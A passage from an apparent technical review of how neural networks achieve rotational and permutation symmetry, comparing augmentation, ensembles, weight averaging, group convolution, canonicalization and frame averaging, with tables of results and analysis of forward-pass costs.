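- **Rotation.** Attention gives each pair of points a score of the form xᵢᵀBxⱼ, where B comes from the learned weights. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, and a rotation changes neither. The trained networks did not need exactly this B, because attention uses only the differences between scores in the same row. Their attention patterns hardly changed when the shape turned.
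- **Shifts.** In the first block, attention often settled on a single point, and its output pointed against the original features. This matches a subtraction of one landmark from all the other points, which leaves relative positions that no shift can alter. When the researchers removed the connections that make the subtraction possible, a network could no longer be invariant and solve the task.
- **Scale.** A standard normalization step divides out the size of each feature vector. The attention output was also much larger than the signal that bypasses it, so little information about the original scale got through.

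A transformer can learn invariance from a few shifts, even though counting copies would suggest that it needs infinitely many. Subtracting a landmark works for every shift, so the network can learn that operation without seeing every position. The tasks also differ in difficulty, since telling a chair from a table tolerates errors that would ruin a prediction of molecular energy.

This is some of the best evidence that networks can learn a symmetry rather than just memorize orientations, but it comes from tiny networks on point sets. Santos-Escriche and colleagues warn against treating augmentation as a uniform substitute for built-in symmetry. Augmentation that works for rotations may not work for shears.

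### Ensembles that are symmetric when their members are not

An ensemble is a set of networks that start from different random weights, train separately and pool their predictions. Gerken and Kessel (2024) proved in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* that a large enough ensemble of very wide networks is equivariant if its members train on every transformed copy of the data. This holds throughout training and for every input, including those unlike any in the training set, even though no single member is equivariant.

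The proof takes the limit of infinitely wide networks. In that limit, the ensemble's prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights come from a measure of similarity between inputs. For a simple fully connected network, rotating both inputs leaves their similarity unchanged. Rotating a new picture therefore moves each training picture's weight to another rotated copy of that picture. In an invariant task, all these copies have the same label, so the prediction stays the same.

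*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2024) removed the need for infinite width and allowed training on random copies in small batches. Rotating a network's input has the same effect as rotating its weights the opposite way, for example by turning every filter in a convolutional layer. Random initial weights usually favour no direction, so every starting network is as likely as its rotated version. When the training data contain all rotations equally, training preserves this balance. A network that classifies a picture correctly only when it is upright therefore has an equally likely counterpart that does so only when it is sideways, and the mean output over all possible networks is the same for both orientations.

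The result requires an architecture that allows the twin to exist. To test this condition, Nordenfors and Flinth built one convolutional network whose filters keep their shape under a quarter-turn and another whose filters do not. They trained an ensemble of a thousand copies of each on handwritten digits with random quarter-turns, then counted how many of the four rotations of a test picture received the same label as the unrotated one. On digits, the symmetric ensemble scored 3.97 out of 4 and the asymmetric one 3.91. On photographs of animals and vehicles, which neither had seen in training, the scores were 3.89 and 3.66.

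Gerken and Kessel found a larger contrast between an ensemble and its members. They trained networks to predict the energy of a small grid of magnets, which stays the same when the grid is rotated by a quarter-turn. On random inputs far from the training data, a single network's predictions varied over the four rotations by 82% of a typical energy, while those of large ensembles of wide networks varied by about 0.8%.

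| Method | Same label, out of 4 rotations | Same label, out of 16 rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with augmentation | 3.85 | 15.24 |
| Augmentation, no ensemble | 3.41 | 12.77 |
| Rotation built into the layers | 4.00 | 15.08 |

The built-in network is perfect on quarter-turns and slips slightly on finer angles because of interpolation.

Ensembles are therefore awkward evidence for learned invariance, because only their mean is symmetric, as in test-time augmentation, and the individual networks remain inconsistent. An ensemble averages over networks and test-time augmentation averages over views, but both take many passes per query. For quarter-turns, one network gives exact symmetry with four passes, while an ensemble of a thousand networks scored 3.97 out of 4. Ensembles make more sense for people who already run them for accuracy or to estimate uncertainty, since the added symmetry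 takes no further passes. Their size also doesn't have to match the size of the group, although Gerken and Kessel found that larger groups took more members to reach a high degree of invariance.

### Folding the average into one training run

Training a hundred networks takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for the same effect within a single run. Dong, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks*, use networks that learn a probability distribution over their weights. If the distribution starts out symmetric, and rotating it always gives a distribution of the same mathematical form, gradient descent on augmented data keeps it symmetric. A user then draws T sets of weights and averages their predictions. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, but each query still takes T passes.

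Averaging a network's weights instead of its predictions produces a single network that needs only one pass per prediction. In *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026) train a network until it converges, continue for several more passes through the data, and average the weights from the end of each of these passes. Random batches make the weights fluctuate around a good solution, and averaging cancels some of this fluctuation. They also give a theoretical reason why, for wide and well-trained networks, the procedure should improve symmetry more than it improves the overall loss.

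They measured consistency as the share of an image's four quarter-turns that received the most common label among the four. Some of their results, in per cent:

| Data and network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, convolutional (WideResNet) | 65.9 | 74.9 | 87.9 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet-100, vision transformer | 61.6 | 76.3 | 88.7 | 96.0 |
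| ImageNet-100, graph network | 72.4 | 72.2 | 91.1 | 93.0 |
| MNIST digits, small convolutional | 74.2 | 71.7 | 94.6 | 96.9 |

Consistency rose in every setting tested, including those where accuracy fell. On three molecule datasets with 3D rotations, it rose in all nine experiments, while accuracy fell in five. Like an ensemble, weight averaging combines versions of a network that are each inconsistent, but it does so before the model is used. The resulting model is still only approximately invariant, and on CIFAR-100 about 4% of the rotated versions received a minority label.

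### How far learned invariance reaches

The main objection is that a model trained for invariance still gives somewhat inconsistent predictions across transformed versions of an input, and more so when the input is unlike the training data. The WideResNet in the weight-averaging study trained to convergence on quarter-turned pictures, yet before the averaging, 12% of the rotated versions of its test pictures received a label that differed from the majority label for the same picture. The melanoma networks of Young and colleagues, which had also trained on rotated photographs, were inconsistent too.

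The range of inputs in the training data matters as much as how much of the group the augmentation covers. Nordenfors and Flinth point out that their networks had seen rotated nines and could learn to recognise them, but had never seen a rotated car. Such a network may learn what rotated digits look like without learning that rotation is irrelevant. The 82% variation in the magnet experiment is the extreme case, where the inputs were far outside the training set.

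Supporters reply that the remaining symmetry error shrinks as data and models grow. In the TransIP experiments, the error in the latent rule fell by 48% when the training set grew from one million to four million molecules, and the energy and force errors fell too. This is encouraging, but more data can also improve predictions in other ways, so the result does not prove that better symmetry caused the better predictions. The improvement is also slow. If the trend continued, a tenfold reduction in the latent error would take about 130 times as much data, though this extrapolation rests on three training sets.

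Training takes longer as well. On a dataset of small molecules, Bigi and colleagues trained their network, which has no built-in rotational symmetry, for three times as many passes as the published eSEN model. Their network needs less computation per pass, and they estimate that the total was about the same. The training can also carry over to new tasks. Adapting a model from a large materials dataset to a smaller one took less than a twentieth of the passes needed to train from scratch, and gave half the test error.

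Small remaining symmetry errors are harmless for many uses. Bigi and colleagues report that such errors usually leave predicted material properties almost unchanged, though they can cause software to misidentify a crystal's symmetry. The researchers still averaged over a grid of rotations when computing their main scores on a materials benchmark, but this made a significant difference to only one of the five measures, the accuracy of the optimized atomic positions.

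## The case for building the symmetry into the network

Training for invariance leaves some symmetry error, especially on inputs unlike the training data. A network with the symmetry built into its layers has no symmetry error beyond rounding, whatever its weights or input, and it runs only once per query.

### A convolution over the four quarter-turns

A four-pixel picture is enough to show how Cohen and Welling's group convolution works. The left half of the picture is bright, with pixel values of 1, and the right half is dark, with values of 0. The filter has a weight of +1 on each left pixel and −1 on each right pixel, so its score is 2.

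The layer makes three more copies of the filter by rotating its weights anticlockwise in quarter-turns. The copies respond to a bright bottom, right side and top, and add no new weights to learn. The layer scores the picture with all four versions and keeps the scores in order (2, 0, −2, 0) as the extra orientation channel. On a full-sized picture, each filter produces four maps of scores instead of one.

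After an anticlockwise quarter-turn of the picture, the bottom half is bright and the scores are 0, 2, 0, −2, which are the same numbers moved one place along the cycle. The next step sets negative scores to zero, which cannot change the order because it treats each number separately.

The second layer's filter has one weight per orientation, here 3, 1, 0 and 0. Its first output is 3 times the first score plus 1 times the second. Each subsequent output shifts the weights one place around the cycle, so the second output is 3 times the second score plus 1 times the third. In a full-sized network, the filter also has weights for positions, which the layer rotates by the matching number of quarter-turns.

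| Stage | Left half bright | Bottom half bright |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 2, 0, −2, 0 | 0, 2, 0, −2 |
| Negative scores set to zero | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 0 |
| Second layer | 6, 0, 0, 2 | 2, 6, 0, 0 |
| Largest value | 6 | 6 |

The one-place shift carries through every stage, and taking the largest value at the end removes it. The general proof uses the reordering argument that makes an orbit average symmetric, but applies it inside each layer. A group convolution computes (f ⋆ ψ)(g) = Σ f(h) ψ(g⁻¹h), summed over every h in the group. Transforming the input by u replaces f(h) with f(u⁻¹h). Substituting uh for h turns the sum into (f ⋆ ψ)(u⁻¹g), which is the original output with its entries moved. Each layer takes in and returns the same kind of object, so designers can stack any number of them.

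To preserve the symmetry, the four maps from one filter must share one bias and one normalization scale. Downsampling by two can preserve the quarter-turn symmetry, but it preserves shift symmetry only for shifts by an even number of pixels.

The example also shows how group convolution differs from averaging at the output. If the second-layer weights were 3, 0, 0 and 0, each orientation would feed only itself, and the four channels would be four separate networks with rotated filters. Averaging their outputs would give the orbit average of an ordinary network, so output averaging is a special case of group convolution in which the copies never exchange information. The example's weight of 1 in the second place lets a later filter respond to two edges at a fixed angle to each other, whichever way the pair points. An ordinary network can also detect that corner, but it must learn the two edge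 filters separately.

Cohen and Welling tested whether keeping the orientations separate until the end helps. On randomly rotated handwritten digits, an ordinary network had an error rate of 5.03%. A group-convolution network that pooled over the orientations after every layer had 3.21%, and one that pooled only after the last convolution had 2.28%. Early pooling discards the relative angles of the parts, which help to tell digits apart. They did not include an ordinary network with test-time averaging, so the experiment is only indirect evidence for mixing orientations between layers.

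A single pass through a network with built-in symmetry can take more computation than a pass through an ordinary one. Rotating the small filters adds almost nothing, but the convolutions can grow. Cohen and Welling halved the number of filters to keep the number of weights roughly the same as in the ordinary network. Each filter still produced four maps, so a typical layer had twice as many maps coming in and twice as many going out, and needed about four times as many multiplications. A single pass then takes about as much computation as averaging an ordinary network over four views. Keeping the number of maps the same instead reduces the computation to that of one ordinary pass, but leaves the network with only a quarter of the weights.

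### A theorem on the benefit of symmetry

Before 2021, theorists had mostly shown that symmetry reduces the complexity of a class of models, which tightens worst-case guarantees. That left open the possibility that ordinary training finds a nearly symmetric solution on most real problems anyway. Elesedy and Zaidi proved a strictly positive benefit from symmetry.

The theorem generalizes the earlier identity, in which averaging removes exactly the variance of the outputs over an orbit. It assumes that the data and the true function are symmetric, that the group has a uniform distribution, and that the label noise has zero mean and finite variance and is independent of the input. Over all inputs, the gain from averaging is ‖f − f̄‖², the mean squared distance between a predictor f and its orbit average f̄. This distance is zero only if f is already equivariant on essentially all inputs. Any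 equivariant model that is more accurate than f̄ improves on f by more than this amount.

In linear regression, the expected gain from building in a symmetry is proportional to the number of free weights it removes, provided the transformations act as rotations, reflections or reorderings. With 100 inputs, 201 training examples and label noise of variance σ², the gain is 0.99σ² if the order of the inputs does not matter. It is only 0.01σ² if the only symmetry is that the sign of one input does not matter, because that removes one weight. When the output is also a vector, the number of weights removed is the number in a general linear map minus the number in an equivariant one.

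With fewer examples than inputs, building in the symmetry helps even when the labels contain no noise. With 50 examples and 100 inputs whose order doesn't matter, the gain without label noise is about a quarter of the variance of the true signal.

The theorem supports test-time averaging as much as symmetric layers. In linear regression the two are equivalent, because averaging the outputs over the group gives the same predictor as averaging the weights, and the averaged weights need only one pass. Deep networks have no such shortcut. Elesedy and Zaidi leave open whether an unconstrained network could approximate some symmetric functions better than a network of the same shape with symmetric layers. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods* (2021) extends the analysis to kernel methods, which predict by comparing an input with the training examples, but we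 can still infer little from this about large trained networks. For these, the practical question is how large ‖f − f̄‖² remains after training on plentiful or augmented data, because if it is tiny, the benefit is strict but negligible.

### Exact symmetry against its substitutes

Hongbo Wang measured the errors that remain with each substitute for built-in symmetry in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*. The networks learned to imitate a synthetic function of 3D points that is exactly symmetric under rotation. Wang reports equivariance error as the largest departure from exact symmetry, relative to the size of the output. A second measure is the error at new orientations divided by the error at the training orientations.

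| Method | Remaining equivariance error | Error at new orientations, relative to training ones | Passes per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry in the layers | about 0.0000001 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Canonicalization | 0.00000034 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Average over 60 rotations | 0.012 | 1.16 | 60 |
| Augmentation with all rotations | 0.051 | 1.46 | 1 |

Averaging over 4 and 12 rotations did far worse on the second measure, at 466 and 96 respectively. Canonicalization, which first turns each input to a standard position, matched the network with built-in symmetry except on inputs that nearly lacked a unique standard position, where its error grew.

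The design favours the built-in network in some respects. Wang built the target function from the same kind of symmetric operations as the network, so the network was well suited to represent it. The averaged models also used the average during training, so their figures do not apply to averaging a frozen network afterwards. The augmentation result comes from a separate experiment. All the models were small enough for a laptop, and each method had five runs. The table is good evidence for the order of magnitude of each leftover, but weaker evidence for how the methods would rank on a real task.

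Wang proves that an exactly equivariant model must have the same error at every orientation, so the built-in network's ratio of 1.00 also follows from theory, and Wang treats the measurement as a check on the code. The error can still be high. In a related experiment, the training data covered a limited range of orientations, and an error of 1 meant doing no better than predicting no change. With 512 examples, the symmetric network's error was 0.43 everywhere. An ordinary network with seven times as many weights had an error of 0.22 inside the range and 3.15 over all orientations.

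Whether a leftover error of 1% or 5% matters depends on how the output is used. The error can compound when predictions are fed back into the model. Wang repeatedly applied an ordinary network, trained on rotations of up to 90 degrees, to its own output, and its equivariance error rose from 0.04 after one step to 0.45 after sixteen. The symmetric network's error stayed at the level of rounding error. In another test, a planning program used each network to turn an object to a target pose. The ordinary network's pose error was 40% higher at new orientations than at familiar ones. Augmentation cut this increase to 7%, with an interval of 1% to 12%, and the symmetric network showed no increase.

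*On the Role of Rotation Equivariance in Monocular 2D-to-3D Human Pose Lifting* (2026) found a similar pattern on real data. It tested networks that estimate a person's three-dimensional pose from joint positions in a flat image, at 24 rotations of the image. The networks with built-in equivariance and the canonicalized networks had no equivariance error beyond numerical precision. Augmentation left a small equivariance error, but accuracy was nearly constant across the rotations. Augmentation could therefore be enough here for someone who needs only steady accuracy.

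### Limits on what the network can express

A constraint that rules out asymmetric functions can also rule out useful symmetric ones. Many three-dimensional networks get their symmetry by taking weighted sums of vectors and scaling them, so doubling every input vector doubles the output. Wang tested one such network on a task in which objects exert a twisting force on each other. That force involves products of vectors, so doubling the inputs more than doubles it. At familiar orientations, the symmetric network's error was 0.30, against 0.07 for an ordinary network. Adding a layer that multiplies vectors kept the symmetry and closed about a quarter of the gap (the median of five runs). At new orientations, the ordinary network's error rose about twelvefold, making it less accurate than the symmetric one.

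Group convolution has a different limit, since a network designed for quarter-turns isn't guaranteed to be symmetric at 30 degrees. Navarro and Wilkinson (2026), in *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter*, built seven networks, for groups of 4 to 256 rotations, that estimate from synthetic images how well the molecules of a liquid crystal line up. All seven were symmetric to single precision. They had lower errors than ordinary networks with roughly the same number of weights, with or without augmentation, and the errors fell as the group grew. But their rotations are rearrangements of pixels inside a circle, which only approximate true rotations at most angles. The networks are exactly symmetric under these rearrangements, so with the finer groups, their symmetry on a turned photograph still depends on how well the rearrangements match the true rotation.

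Building in a symmetry hurts accuracy most when the assumed symmetry is false. Wang altered the target function so that it also squeezed objects along one fixed direction in the room, and no rotation-equivariant network can represent such a function. In three dimensions, the strongest squeeze raised the symmetric network's error about 600-fold, even at familiar orientations. A compromise adds an unconstrained network alongside the symmetric one and penalizes large outputs from it. The loosest version fitted the altered function about 430 times better, but it gave up exact symmetry even when the function had not been altered. More computation does not correct a false symmetry assumption, just as it did not correct the wrong angles in Adly's ring experiment.

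The case is less clear when the data are only partly symmetric. The photographs in CIFAR-10 mostly show upright objects, yet Cohen and Welling found that building in quarter-turns and reflections reduced the error of a 44-layer network from 9.45% to 6.46%. One likely reason is that edges and textures appear at every angle even when whole objects do not. Adding mirror images and small shifts to the training data narrowed the advantage, with errors of 4.94% for the symmetric network and 5.61% for the ordinary one.

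### Speed, data and scale

Symmetric networks for molecules are often slow because their layers must use special products to combine vectors and more complex geometric quantities. Local canonicalization avoids most of that work. Each atom gets its own set of axes, calculated from the positions of its neighbours, and the network describes everything near the atom in those axes. If the molecule turns, the axes turn with it and the coordinates stay the same, so ordinary layers can process them. When one atom passes information about directions to another, the network converts it from the sender's axes to the receiver's. The axes must come from the geometry, because if they are random and the same for every atom, the method reduces to augmentation, according to *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026).

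Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht (2025), in *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization*, used this method to build a network that ran four to five times as fast as Equiformer, a widely used equivariant model, but was less accurate on most of the properties they tested. For example, its error on one electronic energy level was 19 to 21 thousandths of an electronvolt, compared with 14 for Equiformer.

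Gerhartz and colleagues also compared their best networks with versions that used augmentation instead of local axes. The errors of the equivariant networks fell faster as the training set grew, but the augmented network had the lower error on small training sets. This contradicts the usual advice to build in symmetry when data are scarce because the network then doesn't have to learn it from examples. They note that earlier work with a different architecture and dataset found the same pattern, so it is probably not specific to one model. A small dataset is therefore not enough reason to choose built-in symmetry, at least for local canonicalization.

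More data and more weights can make up for missing symmetry in a network's average error if the augmentation covers the whole group, but in larger experiments they did not make the network exactly equivariant. Wang trained ordinary networks on only part of the range of rotations, with up to 313 times as many weights as the symmetric network and 16 times as much data, and the equivariance error never fell below about 0.34. When the training copies covered every rotation, the ordinary network's average error fell below the symmetric network's as the data grew, but its equivariance error stayed more than 100,000 times larger.

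*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer et al., 2024) varied the computing budget on a benchmark of moving rigid bodies. According to Wang, augmentation closed the gap in data efficiency given enough training, but the equivariant models were more accurate at every budget tested. The TransIP results give less support to built-in symmetry. Its largest model, which learned rotational symmetry from data, beat a small equivariant network on energies but not on forces.

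## How many forward passes consistency takes

For large groups, the case for averaging rests on how much consistency a number of passes far below |G| can buy.

### Why exact symmetry takes the whole group

Tahmasebi and Weber have worked out the price in two papers. The earlier one, *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, considers schemes that give each transformation g a weight ω(g), with the weights adding up to 1, and return

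Σ ω(g) f(g⁻¹·x), summed over every g in G.

Each transformation with a nonzero weight requires one forward pass. The averaging complexity is the smallest number of nonzero weights that makes the weighted average symmetric for every function f in a given class, using the same weights for every input.

Exact symmetry usually takes |G| forward passes, one for each transformation in the group G. Suppose the function class contains a function that outputs 1 on one version of some input and 0 on all its other versions. Whichever version the user submits, one transformation maps it to the version that scores 1, so the weighted average equals that transformation's weight. That transformation is different for each submitted version, so the averages agree only if all the weights are equal. Since the weights sum to 1, each must be 1/|G|, and no transformation can be skipped.

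The result also holds for less extreme functions. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that all |G| passes are necessary once the class includes polynomials of moderate degree. For reordering d numbers, degree d(d+1)/2 − 1 is enough to make every pass necessary, which is degree 9 for four numbers. Simpler classes need fewer passes. If f is a weighted sum of four numbers, averaging over the 4 cyclic shifts makes it symmetric under all 24 orders, because each number is multiplied by each weight once.

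Approximate symmetry takes far fewer forward passes than exact symmetry. Asymmetry can be measured as the squared difference between a model's outputs on two random versions of an input, averaged over inputs and versions. A scheme reaches tolerance ε if, for every function in the class, it shrinks this quantity to at most ε times its value for the base model. The number of passes needed grows only in proportion to log |G| / ε. The bound is four times as large if the difference has to shrink that much for each transformation separately rather than on average.

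The proof draws the transformations at random. A model's output can vary over an orbit in up to |G| independent ways. For each one, the chance that m random copies fail to cancel the variation falls exponentially as m grows. To make failure unlikely for all of them at once, m has to grow in proportion to log |G|.

### The bound and the measurements

The later paper, from November 2026, gives an explicit constant. Let S be a set of randomly drawn transformations, |S| its size and δ the chance of an unlucky draw. The relative error is the typical distance between the sampled average and the full orbit average, divided by the typical distance between a single pass and the full average. (Its square is the ε of the earlier paper.) With probability at least 1 − δ,

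relative error ≤ (8/3) √( log(|G|/δ) / |S| ).

For the relabellings of 20 nodes, |G| is 20!, and its natural logarithm is about 42.3. Setting δ to 0.01 adds 4.6. For a relative error of 0.5, the bound then gives (8/3)² × 46.9 / 0.5², or about 1,335 copies.

In practice, far fewer passes are needed. Tahmasebi and Weber prompted Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, for one-token answers to seven kinds of question about graphs and recorded the probability of each answer. They compared averages over up to 32 random rewritings with an average over 64 others, which approximated the average over the full group, and subtracted the noise in that approximation. On every task where the output varied appreciably, the relative error stayed between 0.9/√|S| and 1.1/√|S| for graphs of 8 to 32 nodes, while log |G|, including reorderings of edges, rose from about 25 to more than 300. A model with 1.5 billion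 parameters gave nearly the same figures.

| Target relative error | Copies, from the bound | Copies, from the measured law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,335 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 5,341 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 33,380 | 100 |

For one fixed model and one input, the mean of k independent random views has an expected squared error of V/k, where V is the variance of the outputs over the orbit, regardless of the size of the group. The logarithm comes from a stronger guarantee, that a single set of rewritings, drawn once, works for every model, every prompt and every way of turning sampled reasoning into an answer.

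For some groups, the number of forward passes must grow with the logarithm of the group's size. Suppose a prompt contains three statements, each of which could read "A is taller than B" or "B is shorter than A", and the model's outputs are averaged over two rewritings, one that flips only the first statement and one that flips only the second. If the model's answer depends only on the phrasing of the third statement, the average is exactly as inconsistent as a single pass, because both rewritings leave that statement unchanged. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that with n such statements, any set of fewer than n rewritings leaves some model with this problem. Relabelling the nodes of a graph seems to require less growth. They computed the exact worst case for graphs of up to seven nodes and found that it hardly changed with the size of the graph.

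Passes count towards these totals only if they go to different versions of the input. Many users of language models sample several answers to one prompt and take a vote, but this does not enforce symmetry. Tahmasebi and Weber prove this with two models that behave identically on the user's prompt but favour different answers on all other versions. The models' orbit averages differ, but no number of samples from the original prompt is enough to distinguish them. With m versions and r sampled answers to each, a simple vote share has variance V/m + W/(mr), where W is the average variance among answers to one version. For a fixed total of mr passes, the second term is fixed and the first is smallest when r is 1, so one sample from each of 16 versions gives a steadier vote share than four samples from each of four.

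### What a sampled average leaves inconsistent

The guarantee holds on average over starting versions, so two versions of one input can still receive different answers. Suppose a user averages the outputs of model A from the earlier example over only two views, the submitted photograph and a copy rotated a further 90 degrees.

| Photograph submitted at | Two views averaged | Two-view mean | Full average |
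|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.95 and 0.90 | 0.925 | 0.675 |
| 90° | 0.90 and 0.15 | 0.525 | 0.675 |
| 180° | 0.15 and 0.70 | 0.425 | 0.675 |
| 270° | 0.70 and 0.95 | 0.825 | 0.675 |

The variance over the orbit has fallen from 0.101 to 0.043, but in a two-class task the label is still wrong when the photograph is upside down. Drawing new views for every query would add another inconsistency, because the same photograph submitted twice could receive two different labels.

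The number of copies needed for a stable label depends on Δ, the top class's lead over the runner-up in the full average. Tahmasebi and Weber show that a sampled average can choose a different class only if the squared error of its scores is at least Δ²/2. Combined with the measured law, this limits the chance of a different label to at most 2V/(|S|Δ²), where V is now the sum of the variances of all the class scores. If V is 0.1 and the lead is 0.5, eight copies bring the limit down to 10%. With a lead of 0.1, it takes 200. Actual disagreement is usually rarer than this limit, but it does depend on the lead, so a fixed budget of 16 copies will give much more stable labels when the lead is large than when it is small.

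### Choosing the views from the input

The lower bound of |G| passes applies to schemes that weight the views the same way for every input. Schemes that choose the views according to the input can use fewer. Puny, Atzmon and colleagues (2021), in *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design*, call such a choice a frame. A frame assigns each input a set of transformations, and transforming the input by g must also transform every member of the set by g. The network then processes the same views for every transformed version of an input, so the average is exactly invariant.

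For a molecule, Puny and colleagues subtract the centre of the atoms' positions and find the direction in which the atoms are most spread out, then the next such direction at right angles to it, then the third. These principal axes turn with the molecule. Each axis can point either way, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to set up the axes, or 4 if mirror images do not count as a symmetry. In that case four passes, one for each set of axes, give exact symmetry under the infinite group of rotations and translations.

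The recipe fails when two directions have equal spread. Methane's four hydrogen atoms sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so their spread is the same in every direction and the molecule has no unique principal axes. Symmetric inputs cause a related problem, because a frame must contain at least as many transformations as the input has symmetries. Many of those transformations produce identical views, however, and Puny and colleagues show that a random sample from the frame works well for such inputs.

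Canonicalization uses a frame with one member, so it takes a single forward pass. In *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat frames in general as a kind of canonicalization and use this view to design frames for eigenvectors that improve on earlier ones and are in some cases optimal.

### Why one pass can bring jumps

Sorting a list of numbers gives a continuous canonical form, since a small change in the numbers makes a small change in the sorted list. Sets of points in a plane have no continuous canonical form. If two points each move along a half-circle until they have exchanged places without touching, the set is the same at the end as at the start, so its canonical list must be the same too. But if the list changes continuously, its first entry has to follow one of the points all the way and end at the other point's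 starting position, which is a contradiction. This problem doesn't arise for numbers on a line because they can't change places without meeting.

In *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) use topology to prove the corresponding result for rotations, that no continuous canonical form exists once there are at least as many points as dimensions. For molecules, that means three or more atoms. A discontinuous canonical form will make the output of some smooth networks jump when one atom moves slightly. Training a second network to choose the axes does not avoid this, because the theorem covers every possible choice. It also covers the local axes of Gerhartz and colleagues wherever an atom has three or more neighbours.

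Larger frames do not remove the problem either. For reordering points in two or more dimensions, Dym and colleagues prove that the only frame that always preserves continuity is the entire group of n! orders. For rotations in the plane, no finite frame does. They instead give each view a weight that depends on the input, so that a view can fade out of the average gradually rather than drop out all at once. For 20 distinct points in three dimensions, at most 57 weighted views are enough to handle reordering, and at most 380 to handle rotation, compared with four for the principal-axis frame. A shape classifier may not need the smoothness that the extra passes provide, but there is good reason to use them in a simulation that derives forces from the slope of the energy.

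### Searching for the right view

Another way to save passes is to learn which views are worth running. *Learning Probabilistic Symmetrization for Architecture Agnostic Equivariance* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses a small equivariant network to turn each input into a probability distribution over transformations. The method draws a few transformations from this distribution, runs an ordinary network on the resulting views and averages the outputs. Transforming the input transforms the distribution in the same way, so the average is exactly symmetric in expectation, but only approximately so for a finite sample. The method trains both networks together, so it does not suit a model that has to stay frozen.

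In *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling*, Kim, Kaba and colleagues (2026) leave the main network unchanged. They deal with transformations such as arbitrary stretches and changes of perspective, which, like changes of unit, form groups with no uniform distribution. The method therefore tries to undo the transformation applied to the input. An energy function scores how unlike the training data an image is. Each search starts from a random transformation and takes 50 steps towards transformations with lower energy, adding random noise that shrinks with each step so that the search does not settle too early on a poor candidate. After 64 searches, the classifier runs on the candidate with the lowest energy.

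A plain classifier's accuracy fell from 99.4% on untouched handwritten digits to 55.5% on digits under random affine transformations. Using the classifier's own confidence as the energy raised accuracy on the transformed digits to 82.6%. Using a separate generative model of clean digits instead raised it to 97.0%, compared with 95.1% for a network with affine symmetry in its layers. With the classifier's confidence as the energy, each step evaluates the classifier on two noisy candidates, so one digit takes 64 × 50 × 2 = 6,400 evaluations, plus the gradients that guide the steps. A shorter search, with 10 steps and one candidate per step, reached only 75.5%.

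### Grids for rotations

Random sampling is inefficient for rotations because random orientations cluster in some places and leave gaps in others. A quadrature grid places the orientations systematically and gives each one a weight. For rotation about a single axis, any function of the angle is a sum of waves that complete 0, 1, 2 or more cycles in a full turn. Its average over all angles is the part with 0 cycles. Averaging over N equally spaced angles exactly cancels every wave of 1 to N − 1 cycles. So if the output contains no wave with more than L cycles, L + 1 passes give the exact average over all angles.

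*DPA4* (2026), on a network for the forces between atoms, describes a rotation in three dimensions by the point to which it moves the north pole and a spin about the axis through that point. A grid of rotations therefore combines points on a sphere with equally spaced spins. A Lebedev grid, a standard set of weighted points on the sphere, needs about (t + 1)²/3 + 2 points to be exact up to degree t, the counterpart of the number of cycles. According to *SO(3) quadratures in angular-momentum projection* (2022), with t + 1 spins for each point, the total number of rotations grows roughly as the cube of the degree.

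*Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026) measures the equivariance error of predictions for Raman spectra, which record how a material scatters light. It uses a grid of degree 9 with 380 rotations, each applied with and without inversion, for a total of 760 forward passes. Refining the grid to degree 13 changed the measured error by at most 0.6%, while estimates from 24 random orientations were off by up to 29%. Measuring an error takes a finer grid than computing an average, because squaring the output doubles its highest frequency. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) therefore uses sphere points that are exact to degree 2L, with 2L + 1 rotations about each point, for outputs with detail up to degree L.

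A neural network's output has no guaranteed highest degree, so averaging over a grid of rotations is exact only for the components below the grid's degree limit. Averaging over the 60 rotations of an icosahedron cancels components of degree 1 to 5, so the error that remained in Wang's test came from components of higher degree.

Grids also help during training. *The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models* (2026) compared training on grid rotations with training on random ones and found that training on the grid left a symmetry error about ten times smaller. When the grid's degree exceeded that of the target function, the model learned the symmetry perfectly. However, good grids are hard to find for continuous groups in general, and the experiments relied on published rules for rotations up to degree 11.

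*DPA4* moves the grid inside the network. Its feed-forward blocks expand their features on 74 points and 4 spins, multiply them there and convert back, which keeps each block equivariant within floating-point precision. Only this small calculation is repeated across the 296 grid points, so a query still takes a single pass through the network.

### Paying per query or paying once

Let K be the number of passes that averaging takes per query, and c the cost of one query to a consistent single-pass model, counted in passes of the base model. If obtaining that model takes T passes' worth of extra training, it becomes cheaper after

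N = T / (K − c) queries.

In one experiment, Tahmasebi and Weber trained transformers with 0.8 million parameters to count the edges of 10-node graphs, for 6,000 steps of 256 graphs each. A model trained on one standard way of writing the graphs needed 16 rewritings per query to reach 99.5% accuracy on graphs written in arbitrary ways. A model trained on random rewritings gave the same answer to all 16 versions, so it needed only one pass. If a training example takes as much compute as three forward passes, a common rule of thumb, training takes the equivalent of about 4.6 million passes. For someone who already has the first model, retraining saves compute overall after 4.6 million / 15, or about 307,000 queries. For someone who has not yet trained anything, random rewritings are the better choice, because both models trained for the same number of steps and T is therefore zero.

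In the work of Kim and colleagues, an affine-equivariant network took 36 hours to train, while their diffusion search, with the generative model as its energy, took 50 minutes for 10,000 test digits, or 0.3 seconds each. Ignoring the time needed to run the equivariant network and to train the generative model, the equivariant network takes less total time after about 430,000 digits.

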